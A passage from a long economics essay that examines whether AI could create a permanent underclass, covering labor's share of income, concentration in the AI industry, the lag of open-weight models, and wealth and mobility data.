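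Albrecht adds that fast progress raises the hurdle, because an AI chip loses value mainly when a better one comes out the next year. He thinks a loss of 30 percent a year is plausible for the most advanced hardware. With another 3 percent for impatience, investments would have to earn 33 percent a year indefinitely.

This last point is weaker than it looks. A chip becomes obsolete because the same money now buys more computing. If an investor needs to earn 33 cents a year on each dollar invested, then once the price of computing halves, the computing that a dollar used to buy needs to earn only 16.5 cents a year. So rapid progress can shorten each machine's life while total computing still grows very fast.

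Scarce land could stop capital from accumulating, as Albrecht says, but that would not necessarily help workers either, because much of the income might then go to landowners. He also overstates the effect of perfect substitution when he says it makes labor worthless. In the bottom row of the table, pay holds steady, as it does in Restrepo's model, and it becomes a negligible share of income only if the number of machines keeps growing.

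Trammell and Patel added notes to their essay on the day Albrecht's reply appeared and the day after, without naming him. In one, they write that "full automation" means both that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. They add that people might still work and that wages "may even be very high." In the other, Trammell writes that a steady arrival of new goods might slow or even block growth driven by capital alone, though he thinks it unlikely to prevent that growth from speeding up permanently.

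The definition avoids Albrecht's objection by assuming the abundance he wants demonstrated. His narrower claim that easy substitution does not by itself take labor's share to zero therefore still holds. But an underclass could form even if labor's share stayed above zero. If capital took 70 or 80 percent of income, which he considers possible, people who own nothing would have to live on wages paid from the rest, and those wages might or might not be enough.

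### When pay rises and labor's share falls

As the bakery table showed, pay can rise while labor's share falls, if output per worker grows enough to make up for the smaller share.

Yango works out when that happens, using a model that separates AI from ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. More AI has two effects on the wage. It raises output per worker, which pushes the wage up, and it takes over work that people did, which pushes the wage down. The balance depends on the elasticity between labor and AI, and there are two thresholds:

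- Labor's share falls if the elasticity is above 1.
- The wage falls only if the elasticity is above 1 divided by ordinary capital's share of income. With a share of 0.33, that is about 3.

Between 1 and 3, workers earn more but get a smaller share of the total. The table shows the effect of 10 percent more AI when the amounts of labor and ordinary capital stay the same. The middle row is Yango's main case, and the other two apply the same formulas to the same starting shares.

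| Elasticity between labor and AI | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.4% | +3.4% | +2.1% |
| 2 | +1.4% | +0.4% | −1.0% |
| 5 | +1.4% | −0.3% | −1.6% |

The wage falls in the bottom row because AI that closely resembles labor leaves each worker with less equipment, as Barnett says in his short-run argument.

Yango considers an elasticity above 3 implausible because it is far higher than existing estimates. But those estimates are for ordinary capital, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. Software that could do an accountant's entire job would be a much closer substitute for the accountant than a spreadsheet is. The result is therefore reassuring about AI that does part of a job, but it is weak evidence about AGI.

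Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labor share has helped American workers. They estimate that the decline accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that a further 1 percent fall in the share would raise average pay by 2.4 percent.

These numbers deserve little weight, because the formula behind them depends on the unit used for capital. Autor and Kausik measure capital in dollars per hour worked. If they had used thousands of dollars and left their other estimates alone, they would have found with the same formula that a falling labor share lowers pay. Their general point, that pay and labor's share can move in opposite directions, does not depend on the formula. They also warn that this point applies only to competitive markets. If labor's share falls because powerful companies raise prices or hold down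 pay, workers lose.

### The American figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has tracked labor's share of business output since 1947. In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 52.8 percent, the lowest on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The averages below come from S&P Global (2026), and the quarterly figures come from Crosby (2026), *A new low for American workers*.

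| Period | Labor share |
|---|---|
| 1980s average | 62.4% |
| 1990s average | 61.7% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Average since the start of 2020 | 55.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

If the US labor share of national income were as high as it was in early 2000, workers would receive about 21 percent more from the same output. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech published in November that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

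Labor's share of business revenue probably fell again in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that unit labor costs, what businesses pay workers for each unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent. Unless prices fell at least as fast, the share went down.

A separate Commerce Department measure also shows workers' share of income falling. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 when they fall below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

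Real hourly compensation fell 1.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026), although output per hour was 2.8 percent higher than a year earlier. This decline covers only one quarter, but the November figures described earlier also show prices rising faster than hourly pay.

### Disputes over the measure

The two official figures differ because the Bureau of Labor Statistics covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn for their work, while the Commerce Department covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay. If a plumber leaves a firm to work alone, the plumber's earnings no longer count toward the Commerce Department's figure.

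Depreciation causes a bigger problem. Suppose an economy earns $100, pays its workers $50 and spends $15 replacing worn-out equipment. Labor's share is 50 percent of the total, or 59 percent of the $85 left after replacing equipment. If equipment goes out of date faster, so that replacing it costs $20, and pay falls to $47, labor's share of the total drops by 3 points, but its share of the remaining $80 is still 59 percent. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, so a boom in data centers could lower labor's share of the total, which is the usual measure, without making owners much better off.

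However, depreciation is unlikely to explain the whole fall. National income excludes depreciation, and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative put labor's share of it at 54.7 percent in the second quarter. Common Dreams reports that this was also the lowest on record.

Small changes from one quarter to the next mean little because the government keeps revising the figures. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported a record low of 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025. A few months later Indeed Hiring Lab described 54.1 percent, the first estimate for early 2026, as the lowest ever, which could be true only if the 2025 figure had been revised upward. The government later lowered the early 2026 estimate to 53.7 percent. Revisions of a few tenths of a point are too small to cast doubt on the 11-point fall since 2000.

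Autor and Kausik studied eleven other rich countries, including Germany, Japan, France and the United Kingdom, and found that labor's share of income rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021, by about 0.06 percent a year. Over the whole period, that adds about one percentage point to a share of 60 percent. These countries bought much the same computers and industrial robots as the United States, so technology alone cannot explain the American decline.

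### How much of the fall comes from AI

Most of the American fall happened before AI could have caused it. The latest figure is 11.1 points below its early 2000 level, but only 2.7 points below the average since the start of 2020. Even if AI caused all of the 2.7-point drop, it would explain about a quarter of the decline. GDN Online attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalization. Autor and Kausik also list the growing dominance of large firms and an aging population among the leading explanations.

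Economists are also cautious about AI's role in recent years. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, says the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists early effects of AI as one possible cause of those gains, along with greater efficiency and a better allocation of workers. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) points to workers' loss of the bargaining power they briefly had during the pandemic. None of these sources estimates AI's contribution.

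The timing within large companies is a little more suggestive of an effect from AI. FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows employees' share of corporate output rising by 1 percent over the year to the end of 2024. It was flat over the year to early 2025, then fell by 0.7 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2025. The share therefore did not decline over 2024, which fits the Danish finding that chatbots had not changed pay by the end of that year. A decline that began in 2025 could reflect the coding agents that came later, but many other things changed that year too.

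AI can also lower labor's share without replacing anyone. Suppose workers receive 54 percent of output, and a boom in AI chips adds 2 percent to the economy, with a fifth of the new income going to workers. Labor's share falls to 53.3 percent, although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. Corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Crosby, and some of that increase may come from other companies' spending on data centers. If so, part of the decline in labor's share would reverse when construction slows. A decline caused by machines doing people's work would continue, and it would appear in the industries that use AI as well as in those that sell it.

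## Whether a few AI companies would keep the gains

The third premise is that a handful of AI developers and their investors would keep most of the income that passes from workers to owners. That income could instead go to the shareholders of ordinary businesses, though people often treat the two outcomes as one.

Suppose an insurer pays its claims staff $10 million a year, and AI could do their work with $1 million of computing a year. Replacing the staff would save $9 million annually, and competition would determine who gets it.

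| Competition | Who gets most of the $9 million |
|---|---|
| Only one developer's AI can do the work | That developer, which can charge almost $10 million |
| Developers compete, but insurers do not | The insurer's shareholders |
| Developers compete, and so do insurers | Policyholders, through lower premiums |
| Developers compete, but depend on one chip company | The chip company, by charging more for chips |

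The claims staff lose their wages in every row, even where competition refutes the third premise.

### The natural monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Railways are the usual example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of track. AI seems similar, since training a leading model is very expensive but using it to answer one more question is cheap. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly for this sort of reason. Some legal scholars add that a popular model collects more data from its users, which improves the model and attracts still more users.

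In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that whether the market can support several developers depends on the cost of training compared with the size of the market. Their rough figures for a leading developer in 2025 are $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it for customers, and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, splitting the market between two developers would raise total costs from $6 billion to $7 billion, still less than revenue, so the market could support both.

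They also argue that catching up is cheap. The cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Performance rises slowly with computing power, so a developer can save most of the cost by accepting slightly lower performance. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million, though that figure excludes the cost of the research that made it possible.

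Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matters less than it did because developers now improve models mainly by rewarding correct answers, which takes well-designed problems rather than millions of users. They add that customers have different tastes. Someone who likes Claude for programming and ChatGPT for mathematics may pay for both.

An AI developer whose chips are all busy can copy its model onto more chips without training it again. This undermines Goldstein and Salib's comparison with a factory that has high building costs. They say such a factory need not become a monopoly because, once it is full, a second firm can build the next one as cheaply as the first firm can. Strictly, then, AI still fits the definition of a natural monopoly. But Goldstein and Salib do show that the market can support several developers as long as training costs stay small compared with revenue.

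The best argument against them is that staying near the front costs far more than one training run. Press reports summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* put OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion and its revenue at $13.07 billion. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses mainly to research and growth. But if a developer has to keep doing that research to stay in the market, a new rival would have to pay for it too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Much of that computing will serve customers rather than train models, but very few companies could sign contracts of that size.

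### Companies that own the chips and data centers

Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their argument. They acknowledge that those markets look more concentrated than the market for models, and that a company with a strong position in either could end up with the gains.

This is a large omission, because the companies that rent computing to AI developers often compete with them. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law-journal article, examines how a supplier could refuse to sell computing to rival developers, or a platform owner could sign exclusive deals that keep rivals from reaching customers. Close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to Microsoft. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

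So a few companies could keep the gains even if AI developers did not. Concentration at one level of the industry can also reduce concentration at another. For instance, Google's own chips compete with those of Nvidia, which used to have almost all of that market.

### What the developers earn

The price of using AI models has fallen fast. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that models process) for o3 in January 2025, and $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model, in August. This compares only two list prices, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that costs fall 13-fold each year.

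Developers' costs are falling along with their prices, so falling prices don't show that developers are failing to make money. Profits are better evidence, and they differ a lot between the two largest independent developers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recent revenue, as a yearly rate | About $50 billion (end of November 2026) | About $67 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
| Recent operating result | Loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter | Loss of $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026 |

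The figure for OpenAI's revenue comes from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, and the figure for its loss comes from Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The figure for Anthropic's revenue is its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion multiplied by four. The companies calculate revenue differently, so the comparison is approximate.

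Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares. Excluding employees' pay in shares and some charitable gifts, Anthropic made a profit of $1.6 billion, about 10 percent of revenue.

OpenAI's customers pay less than the company spends, so its investors are subsidizing them. A company can also take such losses to outlast its rivals, then charge more once it has a monopoly. Anthropic's results show that a leading developer can already come close to covering its costs, even while it invests heavily.

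Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has had a secure lead. Anthropic's adjusted profit margin fell from 19 percent in the second quarter to 11 percent in the third. According to Mowshowitz, customers disliked several of Anthropic's models that quarter, and OpenAI's were impressive. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 to a poor reception, and its revenue stopped growing. It finished November about 20 percent below its own target, while Google's newest model was gaining customers.

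*The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, concludes that lasting market power and proven harm to competition "remain elusive." That fairly describes the market so far, but it is weaker evidence about a future in which AI does a large share of all work, because the winners would gain much more and the losers might run out of money.

### How far behind open-weight models are

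Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most direct threat to developers' profits. Any cloud company can offer the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the computing costs. A closed developer can charge a high price only for tasks that its own model does better than the open-weight ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days at its release on November 4, and the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Lags at release show no clear trend over the years. Llama 3.1 405B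 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

These figures may make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares results on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, whether or not they mean to. Raschka also points out that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

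Open-weight models are much cheaper, however. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found one that cost 30 percent as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and scored two points lower on a common index. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it took these numbers from published scores and price lists.

This competition depends on companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to train, and on governments allowing them to. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

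### Customers who cannot easily switch

A cheaper model puts little pressure on prices if customers can't move to it. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within 6 to 12 months but the cost of switching does not. It says Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 54 percent of the business market for AI coding. Companies have built it into the systems that test and release their software and into their procedures for following regulations, and they would have to redo that work to replace it.

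Some venture investors draw the opposite conclusion from the same market, saying that coding agents did not become winner-take-all. They have a financial interest in this claim. A fund that has backed a small coding company wants buyers for its shares to believe the leader hasn't already won, and a fund that has backed the leader wants regulators to see plenty of competition. After Anthropic's public offering, the venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed each had a stake worth about $25 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*).

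The investors are right that nobody has taken the whole market, since 54 percent leaves nearly half to others. Programmers have also shown that they will consider leaving. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI was courting Claude's users in April 2026, when they were complaining about quality, limits and outages. But a market with two or three winners can still make a few companies very rich, which is all the third premise requires.

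Coding agents may also become easier to replace as they improve. If an agent can do a week of a programmer's work, it can probably do much of the work of switching a company to a rival agent.

### When a few months matter

For most uses, a lag of four months hardly matters. Suppose a new model can do legal research that would save customers $100 million a month for ten years. If cheap copies arrive after four months, the developer can collect at most $400 million of the $12 billion saved, or about 3 percent. Customers and the firms that serve them get the rest.

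But leading developers don't stop at one task. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so the open ones are always catching up. Its author still pays for a closed model. How much the leaders can keep then depends on how quickly the value of AI's work is growing. If that value doubles at a steady rate:

share that only the leaders can supply = 1 − ½ᵏ, where k = lag ÷ doubling time

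The table uses a lag of four months throughout.

| Time for the value of AI's work to double | Share that only the leaders can supply |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 6% |
| 1 year | 21% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 1 month | 94% |

In the top row, cheap rivals can do nearly everything that the leaders can. In the bottom row, they are still only four months behind, but they can do almost nothing of value by comparison. Nobody has measured this doubling time. The length of software tasks that leading models can complete doubles about every four months, but a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much.

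The lag could also grow if AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making this the core of its business plan. The company calls it "closing the loop" and says it will lose to rivals without it. Suppose a leader does research at twice the normal speed, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, while a rival that starts four months behind works at the normal speed. After a year, the rival would need another 16 months at its own pace to get to where the leader was by then. If the leader kept speeding up, the rival might never catch up.

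Rivals can also use AI, including open-weight models, for their research, and so far they have kept pace. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release, a shorter lag than its predecessor's. This is evidence against a runaway lead among publicly sold models, but it can't rule out one among models that companies keep to themselves.

A short lead can also be enough if the leader uses it to gain something lasting. A company four months ahead could sign long contracts for scarce chips or electricity, leaving rivals short of them even after they matched its model. A short lead matters more in cybersecurity than in translation, because a hospital under attack cannot wait six months for a cheaper product, as a translation customer can.

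### Market value and power over other people

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising about $93.5 billion at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Google, Microsoft and five chip companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and the offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The other values below are based on the $1.5 trillion figure.

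| | Share price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| Close on the first day, November 19 | $97 | $1.75 trillion |
| Low point the following week | $74 | $1.3 trillion |
| Close on November 30 | $106 | $1.9 trillion |
| December 4 | About $120 | $2.2 trillion |

The first-day price comes from Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The next two come from AiSeek's news summary, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the last comes from Forlini. Within two weeks, the company's value rose by more than $800 billion from its lowest point. The company's power over people outside it can hardly have changed by two-thirds in that time.

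A share price reflects the profits that investors expect. To earn 5 percent a year on $2.2 trillion, Anthropic would have to make $110 billion a year, about 15 times its adjusted profit at the third-quarter rate. So investors expect a few companies to keep a lot of the gains. Their opinion deserves some weight because they lose money if wrong, but a price that moves this much is not a precise forecast.

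Goldstein and Salib describe a future that would disappoint those investors. By 2045 the world economy has grown about sixfold. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profits to 1 percent of revenue, or $100 billion each. Most of the gains go to their customers, and wealth might become more equal than it is today. Goldstein and Salib say the companies would still be "immensely powerful."

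Market value also doesn't show who makes a company's decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of Anthropic's directors. Neither the founders' special share nor the trust's earns any profit, while Google and the other companies in the private sale got a claim on profits but almost no votes.

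The four companies in Goldstein and Salib's example would do about 6 percent of the world's work on thin profits. If hospitals, banks and governments relied on one of these companies and could not switch, its managers could decide what its AI would refuse to do for them, or cut them off. Whatever its shares were worth, the company would have much less power over these customers if they could move to another supplier within a week.

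## What could make the division permanent

The fourth premise is that if owners took most of the gains from AI, the people who lost out would not recover later, and neither would their children. If either did recover, the underclass would not be permanent. The essay *Will You Escape the Permanent Underclass?* predicts a class of people "structurally blocked from building any wealth and thus locked into poverty."

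How hard that is to show depends on how long "permanent" lasts:

- Lifelong: displaced workers never get back what they lost. This requires only that their experience be worth much less to any new employer.
- Hereditary: their children cannot rise either. Wages would have to stop being a way to build up savings, leaving inheritance as the main source of wealth.
- Irreversible: nothing ever undoes the division. Present property rights would have to last, and wars, taxes, careless heirs and new companies would have to stop breaking up fortunes.

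### Workers who never recover

Long before AI, losing a job often reduced workers' earnings for years. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used Pennsylvania earnings records from 1974 to 1986 to follow people who had spent at least six years with one employer and then left while it was cutting much of its staff. Several years later, these workers still earned about 25 percent less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. The losses varied little with age or sex and appeared across many industries.

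Laid-off workers also lose more in the long run when unemployment is high. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), used Social Security records to follow men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. Over the next twenty years, those laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings, while those laid off when it was above 8 percent lost 2.8 years. So AI would do more lasting harm if it displaced many people at once than if it displaced the same number over decades.

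The losses from competition with Chinese imports fell on particular places. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some specialized in goods that China had begun to export, such as furniture. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with factory jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points.

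*Places versus People* (2025), by the same three economists and two colleagues, tracks the affected areas and their workers up to 2019. The number of jobs in these areas more than recovered after 2010, but most of the recovery came from workers who had been too young to work when the imports arrived. Many of their jobs were in lower-paid services such as retail and hospitality. Most of the former factory workers did not move to better labor markets. Like the telephone operators, they bore a loss that the next generation partly escaped.

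AI may do less damage to whole towns than Chinese imports did. According to Noema's *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, Chinese competition pushed prices below what American firms could afford to charge, whereas AI lets firms produce the same things with fewer inputs. An insurer that automates its claims office stays in business, and so do its local suppliers, but the claims staff still have to find other work.

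These studies make lifelong losses from AI very plausible, but most of the people in them did not become an underclass. Someone whose pay drops from $60,000 to $45,000 is worse off for life but still has a job. The people closest to an underclass are those who stopped working, and the affected areas still had a smaller share of adults in work in 2019.

### Who owns what at the start

A hereditary underclass needs a stronger mechanism than layoffs, because the children of laid-off workers have usually been able to find work. Trammell and Patel describe how, if nearly all income eventually goes to capital, people's incomes would depend on what they or their parents owned when the change came.

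They measure the starting point with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If three-quarters of a large population owned nothing and the rest owned equal amounts, the coefficient would be 0.75. The coefficient for wealth in the United States is also 0.75, although about a quarter of people there have no wealth or owe more than they own. For income before redistribution, it is 0.42.

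Shares are more concentrated still. In 2023 American households held publicly traded shares as follows:

| Households, by wealth | Portion of shares owned |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

This gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.9. Trammell and Patel expect automation to raise the value of company shares but not of ordinary houses. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A cheap house isn't useful for making robots or electricity, and most of its value comes from the building and the neighbors, not the land. They calculate that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

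Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the Gini coefficient for income could settle at about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

The coefficient doesn't measure how the people at the bottom live, however. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his reply to the essay in *Dos Capital*, says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where other people own galaxies. That world would be permanently unequal but would have no underclass. A house is also worth more to a family with no wages than its investment return suggests, because the family doesn't have to pay rent.

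### Two families

Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening after the transition because rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. The table shows what two families would have after 30 years if one started with $1 million and the other with $100,000.

| | Richer family | Poorer family |
|---|---|---|
| Both earn 5% a year and reinvest it all | $4.3 million | $432,000 |
| The richer earns 7%, the poorer 5% | $7.6 million | $432,000 |
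| The same, but the poorer also saves $20,000 a year from wages | $7.6 million | $1.8 million |
| The same returns, but no wages, and each spends $20,000 a year | $5.7 million | Nothing left in the sixth year |

In the top row, the richer family stays exactly ten times as rich. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes this outcome, in which everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, so everyone gets the same return and the wealth ranking stays the same. With unequal returns, the richer family becomes almost 18 times as rich.

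Wages matter much more than returns. With $20,000 a year to save, the poorer family narrows the gap to about four times, even though its investments do worse. Without wages, it has to live on its savings and soon uses them up, even if both families earn 5 percent. Full automation might raise returns a lot, and at 20 percent a year the poorer family could live on its $100,000 forever, but higher returns wouldn't help a family that starts with no savings.

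### Investments that small savers cannot buy

The rich have earned higher returns partly because some investments are expensive to find and manage. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. He attributed the difference to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

Some investments are also closed to the public. Fast-growing young companies usually belong to their founders, early employees and a few large investors. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in late 2025, according to Trammell and Patel. They attribute the rise to companies whose value lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess and the companies prefer not to explain publicly. They add that if a few people eventually owned nearly everything, companies would have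 little reason to list their shares to raise the small amount everyone else could invest.

Anthropic's public offering is some evidence against this, because ordinary investors could buy in and share the gains that followed. But earlier investors had already made most of the money. Trammell and Patel concede that AI could help small savers by making it cheaper to pool their money or value a secretive company, but they doubt that it would ever give the poor higher returns than the rich.

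### When the young cannot catch up

Today most people build wealth by saving part of their pay, then spend it in retirement. The young start with little, but their labor is valuable, partly because older people have built up machines and offices for them to use. If labor loses its value, the young can no longer build wealth this way. A child's eventual wealth would then depend on how much the parents own, how many children they have and how much they pass on. Talent and a good upbringing would matter much less, because they would no longer raise a person's pay.

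If people lived longer, their heirs would wait longer to inherit. A woman who inherits at 80 could be poor for most of her life and very rich at the end. Trammell and Patel think parents might respond by handing over money much earlier. They also point out that if an heir spent the family's capital, neither the heir nor the heir's children could ever earn it back.

The United States is a long way from this, though it is not an especially mobile society. A study by Raj Chetty and colleagues, cited in The Straits Times' *Income growth alone won't sustain social mobility in Singapore* (2026), found that about 90 percent of Americans born in 1940 earned more than their parents had, but only about half of those born in the 1980s did. Children can earn more than their parents without changing class, so movement between classes is a separate measure. *Class Mobility in the Era of Rising Inequality*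 (Wodtke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this movement hardly changed overall for people born between 1945 and 1990, though it fell among those from the top and bottom classes and rose among those from the middle.

The University of Chicago attributes the stability to two trends that cancel out. The shift from factory work to professional and service jobs, which used to move many people above their parents automatically, has slowed, but people now move more by competing for existing positions. If AI removed professional jobs, it could reverse the shift that used to move people up.

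Wealth inequality may already be holding poorer children back. Schechtl and Torche (2026) found that upward mobility fell more in American localities where wealth inequality rose more. This correlation doesn't establish cause, because a declining local industry could produce both trends.

For now, AI could also make it easier for people to move up. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. An AI assistant also raised the output of customer-support staff by 15 percent on average, and by around 30 percent for the less experienced and less skilled. Such gains might let someone without a degree do work that used to require one. But they help workers only while employers still want a person to use the tool, and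 if anyone can get the same productivity from software, it may not raise pay much.

### People with high salaries and large investments

At the top of American society, workers and owners are increasingly the same people. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), a Noema essay by the economist Branko Milanović and his co-author Nils Gilman, argues that the main change in capitalism since the Second World War has been the rise of people who are rich from both work and capital. Milanović calls this "homoploutia," from the Greek for "same" and "wealth." His homoploutic class consists of people who are in the top tenth for income from work, income from capital and total income.

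About 3 percent of Americans are among both the top wage earners and the top capital owners, and that share has grown since the early 1980s. In Mexico the share is below 1 percent, because well-paid doctors and lawyers there rarely own enough to rank among the top capital owners, and the richest owners do not live on salaries. Spain, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden fall in between, at roughly 2 to 2.5 percent.

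Members of this class in the United States receive about $20,500 a year per person from capital, or more than $80,000 for a family of four, on top of their salaries. Milanović and Gilman consider them almost invulnerable, since they can live on their savings if they lose a job and on their salaries if shares fall. By contrast, 60 percent of American households have negligible income from capital.

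Some people are both workers and owners, which complicates the idea of AI dividing the two. A corporate lawyer replaced by AI would lose a salary but might gain as a shareholder. According to Fortune (2026), Wall Street economists have found that the households most exposed to AI's risks also tend to own enough shares to absorb them.

But it strengthens the hereditary version of the claim. A clever child of poor parents can now get a highly paid job, buy shares with the salary and join the homoploutic class within a couple of decades. If AI did the highly paid jobs, existing members would keep their shares, but newcomers could no longer earn the salaries they need to buy their own.

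In an earlier essay, *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Milanović imagined four classes instead of two. The lowest class has no work and lives on state payments and cheap entertainment. The second consists of service workers on low to moderate wages, who could be replaced at any time. The third is the homoploutic class, and the top class is perhaps thousands of extraordinarily rich people. He thought the homoploutic class might grow, because its members could use their two incomes to buy into the most profitable companies. That would require them to keep their salaries, which he doubts in the later essay.

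### Countries that could stop catching up

The same problem could affect whole countries. Over the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many underused workers and could raise output quickly by importing equipment and methods developed elsewhere. Trammell and Patel argue that if machines can replace those workers, poor countries will no longer have anything scarce to offer, and relative incomes will stay roughly proportional to the capital each country starts with.

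Oil or minerals would help some countries. American companies are building data centers in the Gulf because of its energy. But natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Exports of office work may suffer first. Leigh thinks cheap machine expertise threatens India and the Philippines, which earn a lot by doing such work for foreign companies. People there would have less to fall back on than Americans would. Milanović and Gilman report that 93 percent of households in Colombia and 96 percent in Peru had negligible income from capital in 2021.

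In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht worries more about rich countries without a leading AI developer, such as Japan and most of Europe. He thinks Americans are relatively safe because their government can tax and regulate the companies involved. Other governments cannot, and they may not get access to the best models. When Anthropic first gave selected organizations access to a Mythos model in April 2026, all of them were in the United States, and a few American firms had a head start of about two months. He argues that countries that respond by shutting out American AI could fall further behind, because their firms would have to use worse tools. South Korea and Taiwan once protected their industries and then returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries they competed with.

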